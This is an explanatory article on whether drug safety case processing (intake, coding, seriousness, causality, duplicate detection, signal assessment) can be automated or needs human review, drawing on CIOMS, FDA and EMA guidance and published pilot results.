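# Human-in-the-loop triage versus full automation in drug safety review

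## How drug safety review works and what automation would replace

Drug safety review, or pharmacovigilance, is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines. It continues for as long as a medicine is on sale, because the clinical trials before approval include too few patients, over too short a time, to reveal rare harms. Much of the work relies on case reports, each of which describes one patient who had an adverse event. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Patients, doctors and pharmacists send these reports to the manufacturer or to a regulator. Regulators such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pool them in databases and look for patterns that no single doctor could see.

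The international system grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme through which countries share their case reports. For decades people did nearly all of the work by hand and used computers mainly to summarise data, but this has begun to change. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes consensus guidance for the field, describes the software now in routine use. Some of it codes the names of medicines, some finds duplicate reports, and some performs triage, which means sorting cases by how soon each gets human review, how much it gets and whether it gets any.

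### One case, from the phone call to the label

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman telephones the manufacturer of her blood pressure tablet. She says that her skin turned yellow six weeks after she started taking it, and that the hospital "kept me in for four nights". The tablet's label lists raised liver enzymes as a side effect, but no more serious liver problem.

**Intake.** The person who answers the phone, often a contractor's employee, has to recognise that the call is a case at all. The international standard is EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European text of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns the rules of drug regulators. A valid report needs four things:

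- an adverse event;
- a suspect medicine;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter.

A report needs little information to qualify. An age or sex is enough to identify the patient, and the patient can also be the reporter. The reporting clock starts on day zero, the date when anyone working for the company, including contractors, knows enough to see that all four required elements are present. An error at this point is hard to correct, because if the agent logs the call as a general enquiry, no case is created and nobody later in the process gets a chance to notice.

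**Data entry.** A case processor, often a nurse or pharmacist by training, enters the patient's age, dose, dates, other medicines and test results in the company's safety database, along with whether the event eased when the patient stopped the tablet. The processor also writes a narrative that a stranger could follow without the source documents. EMA asks companies to keep the reporter's own words and to avoid inference. Omissions are the usual danger. If the woman had also been taking high doses of paracetamol, which can damage the liver, and the processor left that out, the doctor who later judges the cause would not know about another possible explanation.

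**Coding.** The processor translates "my skin turned yellow" into a term from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for reported events. The correct term is jaundice. If the processor picks a term for skin discolouration instead, the case is grouped with skin complaints and left out of the count of possible liver injuries for this tablet. One such error rarely matters, but software, unlike a tired processor, tends to repeat its errors, and the same error on every call about yellow skin could hide a liver problem altogether.

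**Duplicate check.** The woman's hospital doctor has also reported the episode to the national regulator. If nobody links the two reports, she is counted twice, and if someone wrongly merges her report with that of another 58-year-old woman, one patient goes uncounted. EMA warns that duplicates harm signal detection, while CIOMS sees little or no consequence for patients when software misses some duplicates in a very large database. Both can be right, because one missed pair among millions of reports has little effect, while counting four patients with a rare event as five overstates the number of cases by a quarter. Regulators repeat the check. EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the EU's case database.

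**Seriousness and expectedness.** An event is legally serious if it is fatal, life-threatening or disabling, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, or is a birth defect. It is also serious if, in medical judgement, it endangers the patient or needs treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The woman's four nights in hospital make her case serious, provided the processor understands that "kept me in" means she was admitted. The company then compares the event with the drug's label to decide whether it was expected. The US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations), gives a closely similar example in which death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised enzymes or hepatitis, because it is more severe. The company's safety physician judges the woman's jaundice unexpected. If the physician had been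 unsure, the ICH guideline would still have required the company to treat it as unexpected.

These two judgements set the deadline. EMA gives the EU limits in its notices on reporting compliance, and eCFR gives the American ones.

| Type of event | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious but expected | 15 days | Periodic report |
| Non-serious | 90 days | Periodic report |

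If the processor misreads "kept me in", the woman's case can reach European regulators 75 days late. In the US, periodic reports are quarterly for three years after approval, due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and then yearly, due within 60 days of the year's end. For an older medicine, the FDA might therefore wait some fourteen months for the case. Clinical trials have separate deadlines. In the EU, unexpected reactions must be reported within 7 days if they are fatal or life-threatening and within 15 if they are otherwise serious. In the US, the deadline is generally 15 days under the eCFR's rule for trial sponsors.

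**Causality assessment.** The safety physician now judges how likely it is that the tablet caused the liver injury, considering whether the timing fits and whether the hospital ruled out viral hepatitis and gallstones. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022), written by two FDA staff members, describes this step as mainly expert judgement and "global introspection", in which the assessor weighs everything together without a fixed formula. The consequences of an error depend on how the case arrived. The woman called on her own initiative, so the rules presume a suspected link, and the company must report her case even if its physician blames gallstones. If the case had come from a study, the company would report it only if the reporter or the company saw a reasonable possibility that the medicine was responsible, so wrongly judging it "unrelated" could keep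 it from the regulator.

The physician also decides what to ask next. Cases that are both serious and unexpected are followed up first, so misjudging seriousness can lose information as well as time. In this example, the physician writes to the hospital and learns that the diagnosis was acute liver failure, which starts a new 15-day reporting period.

**Submission.** The company's reporting staff send the case to regulators electronically. If a company fails to keep records and make the required reports, the FDA may withdraw its approval of the medicine.

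**Signal detection.** After the work on one patient's case, evaluators at the regulator and the company look across thousands of patients for a safety signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed risk that justifies further investigation. Since the late 1990s, statistical software has helped by picking out pairs of medicine and event that appear together more often than the rest of the database would predict. In 2025, EMA and national regulators had 14,555 of these screening outputs to review, covering 2,799 active substances. Suppose one output shows eight further cases of liver failure with this tablet.

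**Signal assessment and action.** An evaluator reads the nine cases, searches the literature and decides whether the pattern deserves a full assessment. Most patterns do not. In 2025, EMA's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals and closed 894 as not valid. Another 33 went to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EU's expert panel on drug safety, and the rest remained open or under watch. National authorities contributed 27 more signals. Of those 60, 26 led to a recommendation to change the product information. For the invented tablet, the committee recommends adding liver failure to the label, with advice to test liver function. An evaluator who wrongly closes the signal leaves other patients without that warning, while a warning about a harm the drug does not cause can scare people away from a medicine they need.

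The guideline behind these company duties, ICH E2D(R1), took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, with a transition period that ended on 18 September (EMA, *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline*, 2026). Where the guideline defers to regional rules, the EU's own module on case reporting (GVP Module VI) continues to apply until EMA revises it.

### How many cases there are

When the FDA launched a single replacement for seven adverse event databases in 2026, it put their combined intake at about 6 million reports a year. That total includes reports on medical devices, foods, animal drugs and tobacco. For human medicines alone, Ball and Dal Pan in 2022 put the number at nearly two million reports a year from industry, plus several hundred thousand directly from the public. EudraVigilance, the EU's database, received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 on medicines already on the market. Each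 follow-up counts as a separate report, so reports outnumber patients. In total, EudraVigilance holds about 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases.

CIOMS charts the growth of VigiBase, the WHO's global database, from 2008 to 2024 and of the FDA's drug database from 1969 to 2024, and links a marked rise to the COVID-19 pandemic. In Europe, growth has recently stalled, at only 0.5% in 2025. At least in Europe, the argument for automation based on volume is stronger when it relies on the existing load than when it assumes continued rapid growth.

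Most reports that reach EudraVigilance are serious. EMA's table for 2025 lists 435,085 non-serious reports, about a quarter of the total. EMA describes a 5% fall in non-serious reports in the accompanying text, but the table shows a rise of nearly 5%. If a triage system handled every non-serious report, people would still have to review about three-quarters of the total.

### What happens to a single case under each kind of oversight

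Suppose that software reads the woman's call and decides whether her case is serious.

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. The software labels a case "serious" or "non-serious", and a processor checks the case and confirms or corrects that classification before it determines the deadline.

In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine makes the decisions and a person monitors it, usually by checking samples. The reviewer might check one case in fifty, perhaps after the decision has taken effect.

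Under full automation, the output takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. Ball and Dal Pan use the term the same way.

If a patient's case falls outside the sample, nobody reads it under either human-on-the-loop review or full automation. Sampling protects later patients by revealing faults that someone can then fix. The meaning of "human-on-the-loop" also varies. CIOMS describes it in one passage as a person checking the machine's result and in another as a person helping to design the system and monitoring its operation. An inspector who meets the phrase in a company's procedures should ask which cases a person opens, and whether that happens before or after the decision takes effect. Real systems often mix the modes, for example by sending a specialist only the cases where the software's confidence is low.

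### Sensitivity, precision and prevalence

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 incoming cases, 200 need a physician's prompt attention. A triage system flags some of the 10,000 for review and closes the rest (the "closed pile") without review.

| | Case matters | Case does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Closed pile | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

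Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of important cases that the system flags, here 190 of 200 (95%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are important, here 190 of 1,170 (about 16%). Prevalence is the share of all cases that are important, here 2%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases mattered, the same software, with 95% sensitivity and one in ten harmless cases flagged, would flag 1,900 of them and 800 harmless ones, raising precision to 70%. But the closed pile would then contain 100 missed cases instead of 10. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little to a buyer with a different mix of cases.

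Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the original example, a system that closed every case unread would be 98% accurate but would miss everyone it was meant to find. Spot checks can also mislead, because a reviewer who opens 100 random cases from that closed pile of 8,830 has only about an 11% chance of finding any of the ten misses.

Many published studies combine sensitivity and precision into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which reaches 1.0 only when both are perfect. Ball and Dal Pan wrote that full automation would need a score approaching 1.0, and that how close it must be depends on the risk an error poses. The score weights sensitivity and precision equally, but overlooking a liver failure is worse than wasting ten minutes of a physician's time, so anyone approving a system needs to see the two figures separately.

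### The question in dispute

One reason to automate routine steps is to free experts' time. Ball and Dal Pan report the FDA's view that experts should spend it on complex questions that affect public health. An evaluator who has to copy dates out of narratives has less time to read the nine liver cases. People also make mistakes, so automation should be compared with the existing human process, including its errors. Ball and Dal Pan's minimum standard is that people and software together do at least as well as people did alone.

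However, the steps depend on one another. The processor who codes the yellow skin may also notice the four nights in hospital, although nobody assigned that check. Automating coding, duplicate checks and seriousness assessment together removes several of these accidental safeguards, and testing each tool separately will not show the loss. The steps also differ in how well someone can correct an error later. The physician can catch a wrong code when reading the narrative, but has nothing to read if a call never became a case. For each step, then, does removing the person from the individual case make patients safer, make them less safe, or make no difference?

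## Deciding which steps can be handed to a machine

Two tests help determine whether a step can be handed to a machine. The computability test is whether people could specify and audit the software's work. The FDA's model-risk matrix rates risk by how heavily a decision relies on the software and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### The computability test

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, call a task computable if people can break it into steps explicit enough to audit. The article is a perspective piece by four FDA staff. Their definition comes down to three questions about each step:

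- What exactly goes in, and what may come out?
- Can someone trace how the system got from the input to the output?
- Is there a reliable, repeatable way to tell a good output from a bad one?

Checking a report for the four required elements does well on all three criteria. The input is the report, the output is a list of missing elements, and a second reader can usually confirm the answer in a minute. Wu and colleagues also consider searching for possible duplicates and extracting predefined items from structured data good candidates for automation.

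Causality assessment is poorly suited to automation. The input has no clear boundary, because assessors draw on knowledge from outside the report, and their reasoning is hard to write down. Niklas Norén, head of research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the WHO's collaborating centre for drug monitoring, describes one failed attempt in *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, an episode of the centre's podcast, Drug Safety Matters. His team wanted to score how strongly a single report supports a causal link, but timing alone proved almost insurmountable, because a delay that is suspicious for one medicine and event can mean nothing for another pair. There is also no dependable set of correct answers to test a machine against, since human assessors fully agree on a yes-or-no causality question in only about 61% of cases, according to Wu and colleagues.

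Most tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. Wu and colleagues list several factors that affect where a task falls, including how standardised the inputs are, how easily someone can verify the output, how much the task depends on clinical judgement, how much error is tolerable and what regulatory consequences mistakes would have. The last two concern harm more than auditing, so it is clearer to leave them to the risk matrix.

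Large language models complicate the test because they can perform a task that nobody has spelled out. A model could write a fluent opinion on the woman's liver failure in the invented case before anyone had defined what a correct opinion should contain. Norén warns that such models have made tools much cheaper to build, but that the tools need validation at least as much as before. Wu and colleagues favour a hybrid in which a language model calls narrower tools, such as a medical dictionary, a set of rules or a small model trained for one job. The system logs each call, so an auditor can see which tool produced which result.

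### The model-risk matrix

The matrix comes from FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft. The agency's examples of AI use include processing adverse event reports.

A company first states the question the model helps to answer. It then describes the context of use, meaning what the model does, how people use its output and what other evidence they consider. Next, it rates model influence and decision consequence separately, and risk rises with either rating. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the FDA wants companies to consider both the severity and the probability of that harm.

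The company has to rate the consequence of an error separately from how it uses the model. Adding a human reviewer can lower the model's influence, but a missed liver failure would be just as harmful.

The FDA gives two hypothetical examples of how to rate a model's risk. In the first, a clinical trial tests a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug in a factory, and the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch before releasing the batch. The consequence of a wrong decision is high because an incorrect fill level could lead to medication errors, but the sample test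 makes the model's influence low, so the risk is medium.

The vial example is weak support for rating the risk as medium when a company checks one case report in fifty. Vials in a batch come off the same production line, so a faulty setting will probably show up in the sample, and the manufacturer holds the batch until the result is known. Case reports differ from one another, so a sample can easily miss one in which a patient described her hospital stay in unusual words. A check made after the decision also protects only later patients.

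A company may still be able to automate a step with a high risk rating, but the FDA asks for stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation as the risk rises. The company can therefore use the matrix to determine how much proof it needs.

### Five steps rated

The ratings below are the author's own, not those of the FDA or of Wu and colleagues. They assume full automation, so model influence is high in every row.

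| Step | Computability | Consequence of an error | Model risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | High | Medium | Medium to high | The required elements form a short, fixed list. If the software wrongly calls a valid case incomplete, regulators may receive it late or never. |
| Duplicate check | Fairly high | Low for a missed pair, high for a wrong merger | Medium for a missed pair, high for a wrong merger | People can usually settle whether two reports match, though some pairs lack the details. A wrong merger can hide a patient. |
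| Seriousness | Medium | High | High | The law lists most of the criteria, but patients describe them in many ways and one criterion needs medical judgement. A serious case with the wrong label can miss its deadline. |
| Causality | Low | High for study cases, lower for unsolicited reports | High for study cases, medium for unsolicited reports | Experts often disagree and use knowledge from outside the report. Companies must submit unsolicited reports whatever they conclude about the cause. |
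| Signal dismissal | Low | High | High | Experts can disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. A wrong dismissal leaves later patients without a warning. |

Most of the steps are rated high risk because removing the person pushes model influence to its maximum, so the risk matrix alone does little to separate them. Computability does separate them, because it determines whether a company could ever produce the proof required for a high-risk use. For example, judging seriousness and dismissing signals are both high risk. For seriousness, a company can collect several thousand past cases, have experts agree on the right label for nearly all of them, and count how many serious cases the software misses. For signal dismissal, experts may not agree on the right answers, and the truth may take years to emerge.

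The table also shows why a company should split a step into narrower questions before rating it. Handling duplicates, for example, involves deciding whether two reports are about the same patient and whether one of them may be removed. Norén points out that wrongly removing a report can delay or hide a signal. Software could therefore link suspected duplicates without review, while a person approves any removal. Software could also ask a reporter for a missing detail without being allowed to discard the report.

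### The case for taking the person out

Supporters of automation cite the volume of reports and the inconsistency and errors of human work. Norén argues the points about volume and error strongly, but does not call for case processing without people.

Norén notes that nobody could search the 42 million reports in the WHO's VigiBase for duplicates by hand, so the alternative to software is no check at all. This argument for automation is weaker for work on individual cases, which companies already do by hand at great expense. Norén says that interest in AI is shifting towards this work because it consumes so many resources and may bore the people who do it, but neither reason shows that automating it would be safe.

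Norén adds that the human error rate used as a baseline should come from everyday work, when people are hungry, bored or distracted, rather than from a tidy experiment. He also describes how adding a reviewer to poor software can fail. A simple rule-based tool may find nearly every true duplicate but also flag huge numbers of false ones. Reviewers grow numb and start rejecting real duplicates too, so the combined system misses pairs that the software had found. He says this has happened at his centre. This is good evidence that a human check can fail, but the tool needed better precision, and removing the reviewer would have let it merge large numbers of unrelated reports.

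CIOMS notes that AI may help address human errors and inconsistencies. A fixed set of rules gives the same answer to the same report every time, but generative models may not, which is partly why CIOMS advises particular caution with them. Consistency is therefore a stronger argument for older, simpler software than for the language models that have revived the debate.

CIOMS says that "some level of human oversight is always required", but it also allows full automation, with no human in or on the loop, if a risk assessment justifies this and the organisation has measures in place to reduce the risk. These positions are consistent because CIOMS also recognises "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide whether to use the system at all, when to use it and when to override it, even if nobody reads individual cases or samples.

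The risk assessment should consider the type of software, its place in the process, and how likely, detectable and harmful its errors are. CIOMS suggests starting with a high proportion of human review and reducing it gradually as the system meets targets set in advance. If a tool that classifies cases by seriousness then starts to miss serious ones, the company might go back to reviewing every case the tool labels non-serious until the fault is found and fixed. The rule sets no acceptable error rate, so an inspector has to judge the company's reasoning as well as its figures.

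### The case for keeping the person

Ball and Dal Pan thought in 2022 that software was unlikely to perform well enough for full automation in the near term. They cited F1 scores from industry that ranged from 0.36 to 0.91, depending on the task. They also thought that keeping a human in the loop was desirable in itself. They argued that experience in aviation suggests automation works better when it supports experts than when it replaces them, with fewer errors, readier acceptance and better performance by the experts.

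They suggested that software might be a candidate for full automation if experts who examine its errors find no obvious pattern in them, and if the errors resemble differences of opinion between experts. A tool for judging seriousness that repeatedly missed reports in which patients say the hospital "kept me in" would fail, however good its average score.

Norén says that where experts cannot agree on the truth, nobody can tell whether the software is getting it right. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software's errors may resemble expert disagreement. If software disagrees with experts no more than they disagree with each other, it may be about as good as one more expert, which could be enough for a borderline seriousness decision that a single processor makes today. That level of agreement is a poor basis for dismissing signals, because the software and the experts may miss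 the same things, and an error affects many patients.

All of the systems that Ball and Dal Pan reviewed predate the current generation of language models. Wu and colleagues argue that, for now, those models do not change the conclusion. Robert Ball is an author of both papers, so the second is an update of his view rather than independent confirmation of it.

The new evidence in the update is limited. In one pilot, a language model judged that ambiguous cases contained enough information to assess causality, though human reviewers had decided they did not. The pilot covered one case series, and its findings are preliminary, according to Wu and colleagues. In another pilot, a small model trained on annotated reports extracted safety information more accurately than Llama-4, a general-purpose language model not trained for the task. Wu and colleagues offer this comparison only as an illustration.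 Neither pilot shows how the best systems of 2026 would perform with careful preparation.

Wu and colleagues' better argument is that no description of how experts judge causality is yet detailed enough for a computer to follow or an auditor to check, and that a more capable model does not automatically supply one. But they call parts of their view time-bound, and expect that the boundary between assistance and autonomous action may move as models, evaluation methods and governance improve. CIOMS also thinks it possible that some AI systems will eventually develop refined medical judgement.

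### Why should a person make the final decision?

Wu and colleagues conclude that "final decisions must remain under human oversight". They give several reasons, which support different kinds of oversight.

Some of the reasons for keeping a human reviewer concern performance. Language models invent details, leave important facts out of summaries and can be too confident about ambiguous cases. Better software could fix these problems, and testing could show whether it had. The lack of agreed answers about causality is harder to fix, but it affects physicians as well as software, because without those answers nobody can show that either's judgements are correct.

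Other reasons concern accountability. The FDA's draft makes companies responsible for meeting their safety reporting duties whatever technology they use. The agency has gone further in manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the FDA told one manufacturer in April that an authorised member of the company's quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. As worded, the requirement does not depend on how often the software is wrong. It is also somewhat at odds with the FDA's vial example, in which software inspects every vial and the manufacturer separately tests only a sample. The article raises the question of whether the amount of review could shrink as a tool proves reliable, and notes that staff who may have to answer for violations have little incentive to review less.

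Accountability alone does not require a person to read every case. A company is already accountable for contractors whose phone calls its managers never hear. It can be accountable for software in a similar way if a named person approves the system, monitors its performance and can switch it off. Human-in-command oversight could be enough unless a regulator requires more, as the FDA has in manufacturing.

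Wu and colleagues argue that a safety assessment has to persuade a human expert, and that only humans can judge whether it deserves to be trusted. They cite joint principles from the FDA and EMA in support of their human-centred approach. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these principles as voluntary and lists human-centric values among them. The principles express what the regulators want and are not evidence about how well people or machines perform. The argument about trust is convincing for signal assessment, where an evaluator has to justify a warning to a committee. It has little force for linking duplicate reports, because the link only has to be correct.

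Norén objects to automating a further task, weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks. He says this judgment is personal, and he doubts that people would want to hand it to anyone else, least of all a computer. Two patients with the same facts can reasonably make different choices, so no accuracy score would settle whether to automate it.

An automated decision to close a case that nobody will reopen is as final as a recommendation to change a label. If the rule on final decisions covers both, it forbids fully automating even the completeness check, which Wu and colleagues consider a good candidate for "high confidence computation". A designer can resolve this by treating an output as final when nobody will see the case again in time to correct a mistake.

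A company should also record why it keeps each human review. If the reason is the software's error rate, the record should state what test result would justify less review. If the reason is accountability, the record should name the person who is accountable for the step. A review that exists because the decision involves a value judgement should stay even if the software's accuracy improves.

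## Automating intake, coding and duplicate checks

Intake, coding and duplicate checks happen early in case processing, and software already does parts of all three. The published results support using software to extract and code case information for a person to confirm. For duplicates, the FDA uses software without having a person confirm each match.

### Extracting the facts

Extraction starts with the original report, which may be an email, a scanned form or notes of a phone call. The software finds the phrases that state the important facts, labels each one as, for example, "medicine" or "adverse event", and fills in the matching fields of the safety database.

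In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues compared BioBERT, a small model built for biomedical text, with Llama-4 on about 800 FDA drug reports in which people had already marked the safety-relevant wording. They trained BioBERT on 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. Llama-4 was tested on the same held-out reports with only written instructions (a "zero-shot" test). The team repeated the comparison on an existing set of annotated vaccine reports.

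| F1 score | BioBERT, trained on the task | Llama-4, instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reports | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Vaccine reports | 0.53 | 0.31 |

All four scores are far below a perfect 1.0, partly because strict marking gives credit only if the software finds exactly where a phrase begins and ends. Suppose the annotator marked "my skin turned yellow" and the software marked "skin turned yellow". Strict marking counts this as two errors, a missed phrase and a false one. A program that found all ten relevant phrases in a report but left words off four of them would have a sensitivity of 60%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 0.60, even if someone processing the report had nothing to correct in the output.

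Llama-4 also made errors more serious than a clipped word. It generated false start and end positions for phrases and mixed up labels. Auditors need correct positions to trace a database entry back to its source sentence. BioBERT produced more exact matches and fewer spurious ones.

The pilot did not score staff, because it used human marking as the answer key. Llama-4 was also ageing by the time the results appeared, sixteen months after Meta released it in April 2025.

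A company trial described by CIOMS comes closer to everyday work. The company first converted the source documents to a uniform format. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, then filled in a template that included hints about where each item usually appears, and a separate step matched the answers to the values the database accepts. The company randomly assigned four experienced processors either to work from scratch or to correct the pre-filled form.

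On average, a case contained 69.4 items, and staff had to correct 2.4 of them, or about 3.5%. The company estimated a time saving of 39%, roughly 20 minutes per case. Accuracy varied by document type, with 85% to 100% of fields correct for clinical study cases but as few as 60% for some cases from patient support programmes, in which companies help patients use their medicines.

Because each case has many items, an error rate of 3.5% per item would leave only about one case in eleven free of errors if the errors fell at random. Errors probably cluster in difficult reports, so more cases than that would be clean, but a company that removed the check would still put many flawed cases into its database. CIOMS does not say which items staff corrected, which matters because a missed hospital stay can change the deadline, while a wrong job title for the reporter does little harm.

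The 2.4 corrections include only the mistakes that staff noticed, and omissions are hard to notice. The company's screen highlighted the terms GPT-4 had extracted where they appeared in the source document, which helps a processor confirm what the software found but may draw attention away from what it missed. If the woman with the yellow skin had mentioned paracetamol and the software had missed it, her form would show an empty box, which looks normal. CIOMS also gives no error count for the processors who worked from scratch. The trial therefore shows that staff worked faster, but not whether the finished cases were better or worse.

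### Translation

A global company also has to translate many reports before processing them centrally. In a second example from CIOMS, a contractor handled reports in 16 languages from 32 countries, and translation into English took about half the effort. In 2021 the contractor and the company introduced a translation assistant, starting with Portuguese. Translation effort fell by about 30%, and they added five more languages. A human translator still checks every output, and the system learns from the corrections.

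The team tracks quality with BLEU, a score from zero to one for how closely a machine's wording resembles good human translations. Within six months the assistant reached 0.6, which the team regards as the level of a human translator. But BLEU is a poor guide to safety, because dropping "not" from a long narrative barely changes the score, yet can turn "was not admitted to hospital" into "was admitted to hospital".

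The correction rate is more useful. Fewer than 10% of translations now need human changes, and the team is considering checking only samples, with sample sizes that vary by language. Sampling would save more time, but the team also uses the full check to measure the error rate and collect material for retraining. If it checked only one translation in twenty, it would notice new problems more slowly, especially in languages with few reports.

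### Coding into MedDRA

Coding converts the reporter's words into a MedDRA term. Wu and colleagues cite ALIGN, a system that uses a language model to generate candidate terms and then evaluate them before choosing one. For "my skin turned yellow", the candidates might include jaundice and skin discolouration. ALIGN's accuracy in MedDRA coding was 87% to 90%.

At that rate, between 10 and 13 of every 100 terms are wrong. The developers built ALIGN for historical clinical trial data, and the result may not carry over to phone calls from patients, who rarely use trial staff's vocabulary. The error rate also depends on what counted as correct. MedDRA arranges its terms in five levels, from specific descriptions to broad organ classes, and a system can choose the right organ class but the wrong term.

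Human coding is inconsistent too. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) examined sets of FDA reports that described the same case and found limited agreement on key fields. They note that event terms are especially prone to differences in coding practice. Some of the disagreement must come from the reporters, since a patient and a hospital doctor describe the same illness differently, so it does not measure the coders' error rate. A fair test would give the same reports to the software and a second human coder, hide the original code from both, and have an expert settle the disagreements.

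The FDA is also studying software that finds and codes the adverse events listed in product labels, according to FDA's *Focus Area Artificial Intelligence*. Once a label is coded, software can compare each new case with it and help sort the cases for review. Having an expert check the codes is promising because the same codes are used for every case about that medicine. An hour spent correcting them improves thousands of later comparisons that any mistakes would otherwise affect.

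### Why simple rules miss duplicates

A duplicate check compares reports in pairs, and a million reports form about 500 billion pairs. If 10% of the reports have a duplicate, there are 50,000 duplicate pairs, so a pair picked at random is a duplicate about once in 10 million. Even a very small rate of false matches would therefore produce many more false matches than real ones.

Requiring nearly perfect agreement between reports reduces false matches. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, an analysis of four large databases, treats two reports as duplicates if they agree on every compared field, or if the only discrepancy is one missing element or one differing character. Such rules are easy to explain and audit, but they would miss the duplicate reports about the woman in the invented case, because the manufacturer coded her event as jaundice and the hospital doctor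 reported acute liver failure. The low agreement that Janiczak and colleagues found suggests that pairs like hers are common. They add that for statistical work, removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than leaving them all in.

### Scoring one pair

Probabilistic record linkage tolerates mismatches by weighing each detail. The weight reflects how much more likely the detail would be if the two reports described one patient than if they were unrelated. The figures below for the woman's two reports are invented.

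| Detail | The two reports | Times likelier if they describe one patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Both female | 2 | +0.3 |
| Age | Both 58 | 50 | +1.7 |
| Medicine | Same tablet, named in 1 report per 1,000 | 1,000 | +3.0 |
| Event | Jaundice; acute liver failure | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Onset date | Same day | 1,000 | +3.0 |
| Total | | 30 million | +7.5 |

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the factor beside it, so the software can add scores instead of multiplying factors. A random pair of reports starts at odds of about 1 to 10 million, a score of −7. Adding 7.5 brings the total to about +0.5, or odds of three to one (a 75% probability) that the reports describe the same woman.

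Matches on rare details matter most. If the medicine were a common painkiller named in one report in 20, the same pattern of matches would give a probability of only about 6%. Without the onset date, the probability for the original pair would drop to about 0.3%. Multiplying the factors assumes that the details are independent, which they often aren't. A medicine and its best-known side effect appear together in many unrelated reports, so real systems have to correct for details that tend to occur together.

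*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the software that Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed for VigiBase. The software computes scores of this kind, then a second model, trained on known duplicates, weights them and sets the cutoff for classifying reports as duplicates. The software also extracts dates from free text and adjusts for how often each country reports a given medicine or event.

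The country adjustment addresses a weakness of the older version, which relied on global averages. In a school vaccination campaign, dozens of children of the same age may receive the same vaccine on the same day and report a sore arm. The older version could mistake these reports for duplicates because such similarities are rare globally, even though they are common locally. It also scored pairs of reports from the same country higher if that country reported rarely, which may have caused more false matches there.

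To save computing time, the software compares two reports only if they share a medicine and each lists at least one event from the same broad MedDRA organ class. An early coding error can therefore prevent the comparison. If the processor codes the woman's yellow skin as skin discolouration, her report goes under skin disorders and the hospital's goes under liver disorders. The software then won't compare them unless they list other events that fall in the same class.

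### How well software and staff find duplicates

To measure precision, Barrett and colleagues had people check a random sample of the pairs that the software classed as duplicates. For vaccines, 92% of the pairs were duplicates. For drugs, 54% were, compared with 41% for an older method. Depending on the test set, sensitivity was 80% to 85% for vaccines and 40% to 86% for drugs. The older method's sensitivity was 24% to 53%. The researchers work at the centre that develops the software, but several of their test sets came from regulators in the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

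For drugs, nearly half of the pairs of reports that the software flagged as duplicates were false matches. That is still a very good result when only one pair in millions is a real duplicate, so the software is good at finding candidates, but it would be reckless to let it delete reports on that basis.

Staff also make mistakes when checking for duplicates. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation from PROTECT, a European research project, in which the older VigiBase software found duplicates that national regulators' rule-based systems had missed. The regulators' systems had detected some of the other pairs, but human assessors, overwhelmed by false positives, had wrongly rejected them. This published finding supports Norén's account of reviewers growing numb and suggests that better precision improves human review as much as it improves the software.

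Careful human review takes a lot of work. For one of the test sets, two FDA reviewers labelled each report and a third settled any disagreements. Of the set's 2,300 reports, drawn from 12 case series, 901 belonged to 237 groups of duplicates. These series may not be typical, but an evaluator who missed every link in them would have counted 237 patients as 901.

### The FDA's duplicate software

The FDA's system resembles the one in Uppsala. *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an inventory entry from the US health department (HHS), says the software extracts clinical details from the narratives and combines them with the structured fields to score pairs of reports. According to CIOMS, the software then joins high-scoring pairs into groups, picks the most representative report in each group and flags the rest as duplicates, to be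 left out of statistical screening for signals. By 30 July 2025, it had processed more than 30 million past reports and was handling about 8,000 new ones a day.

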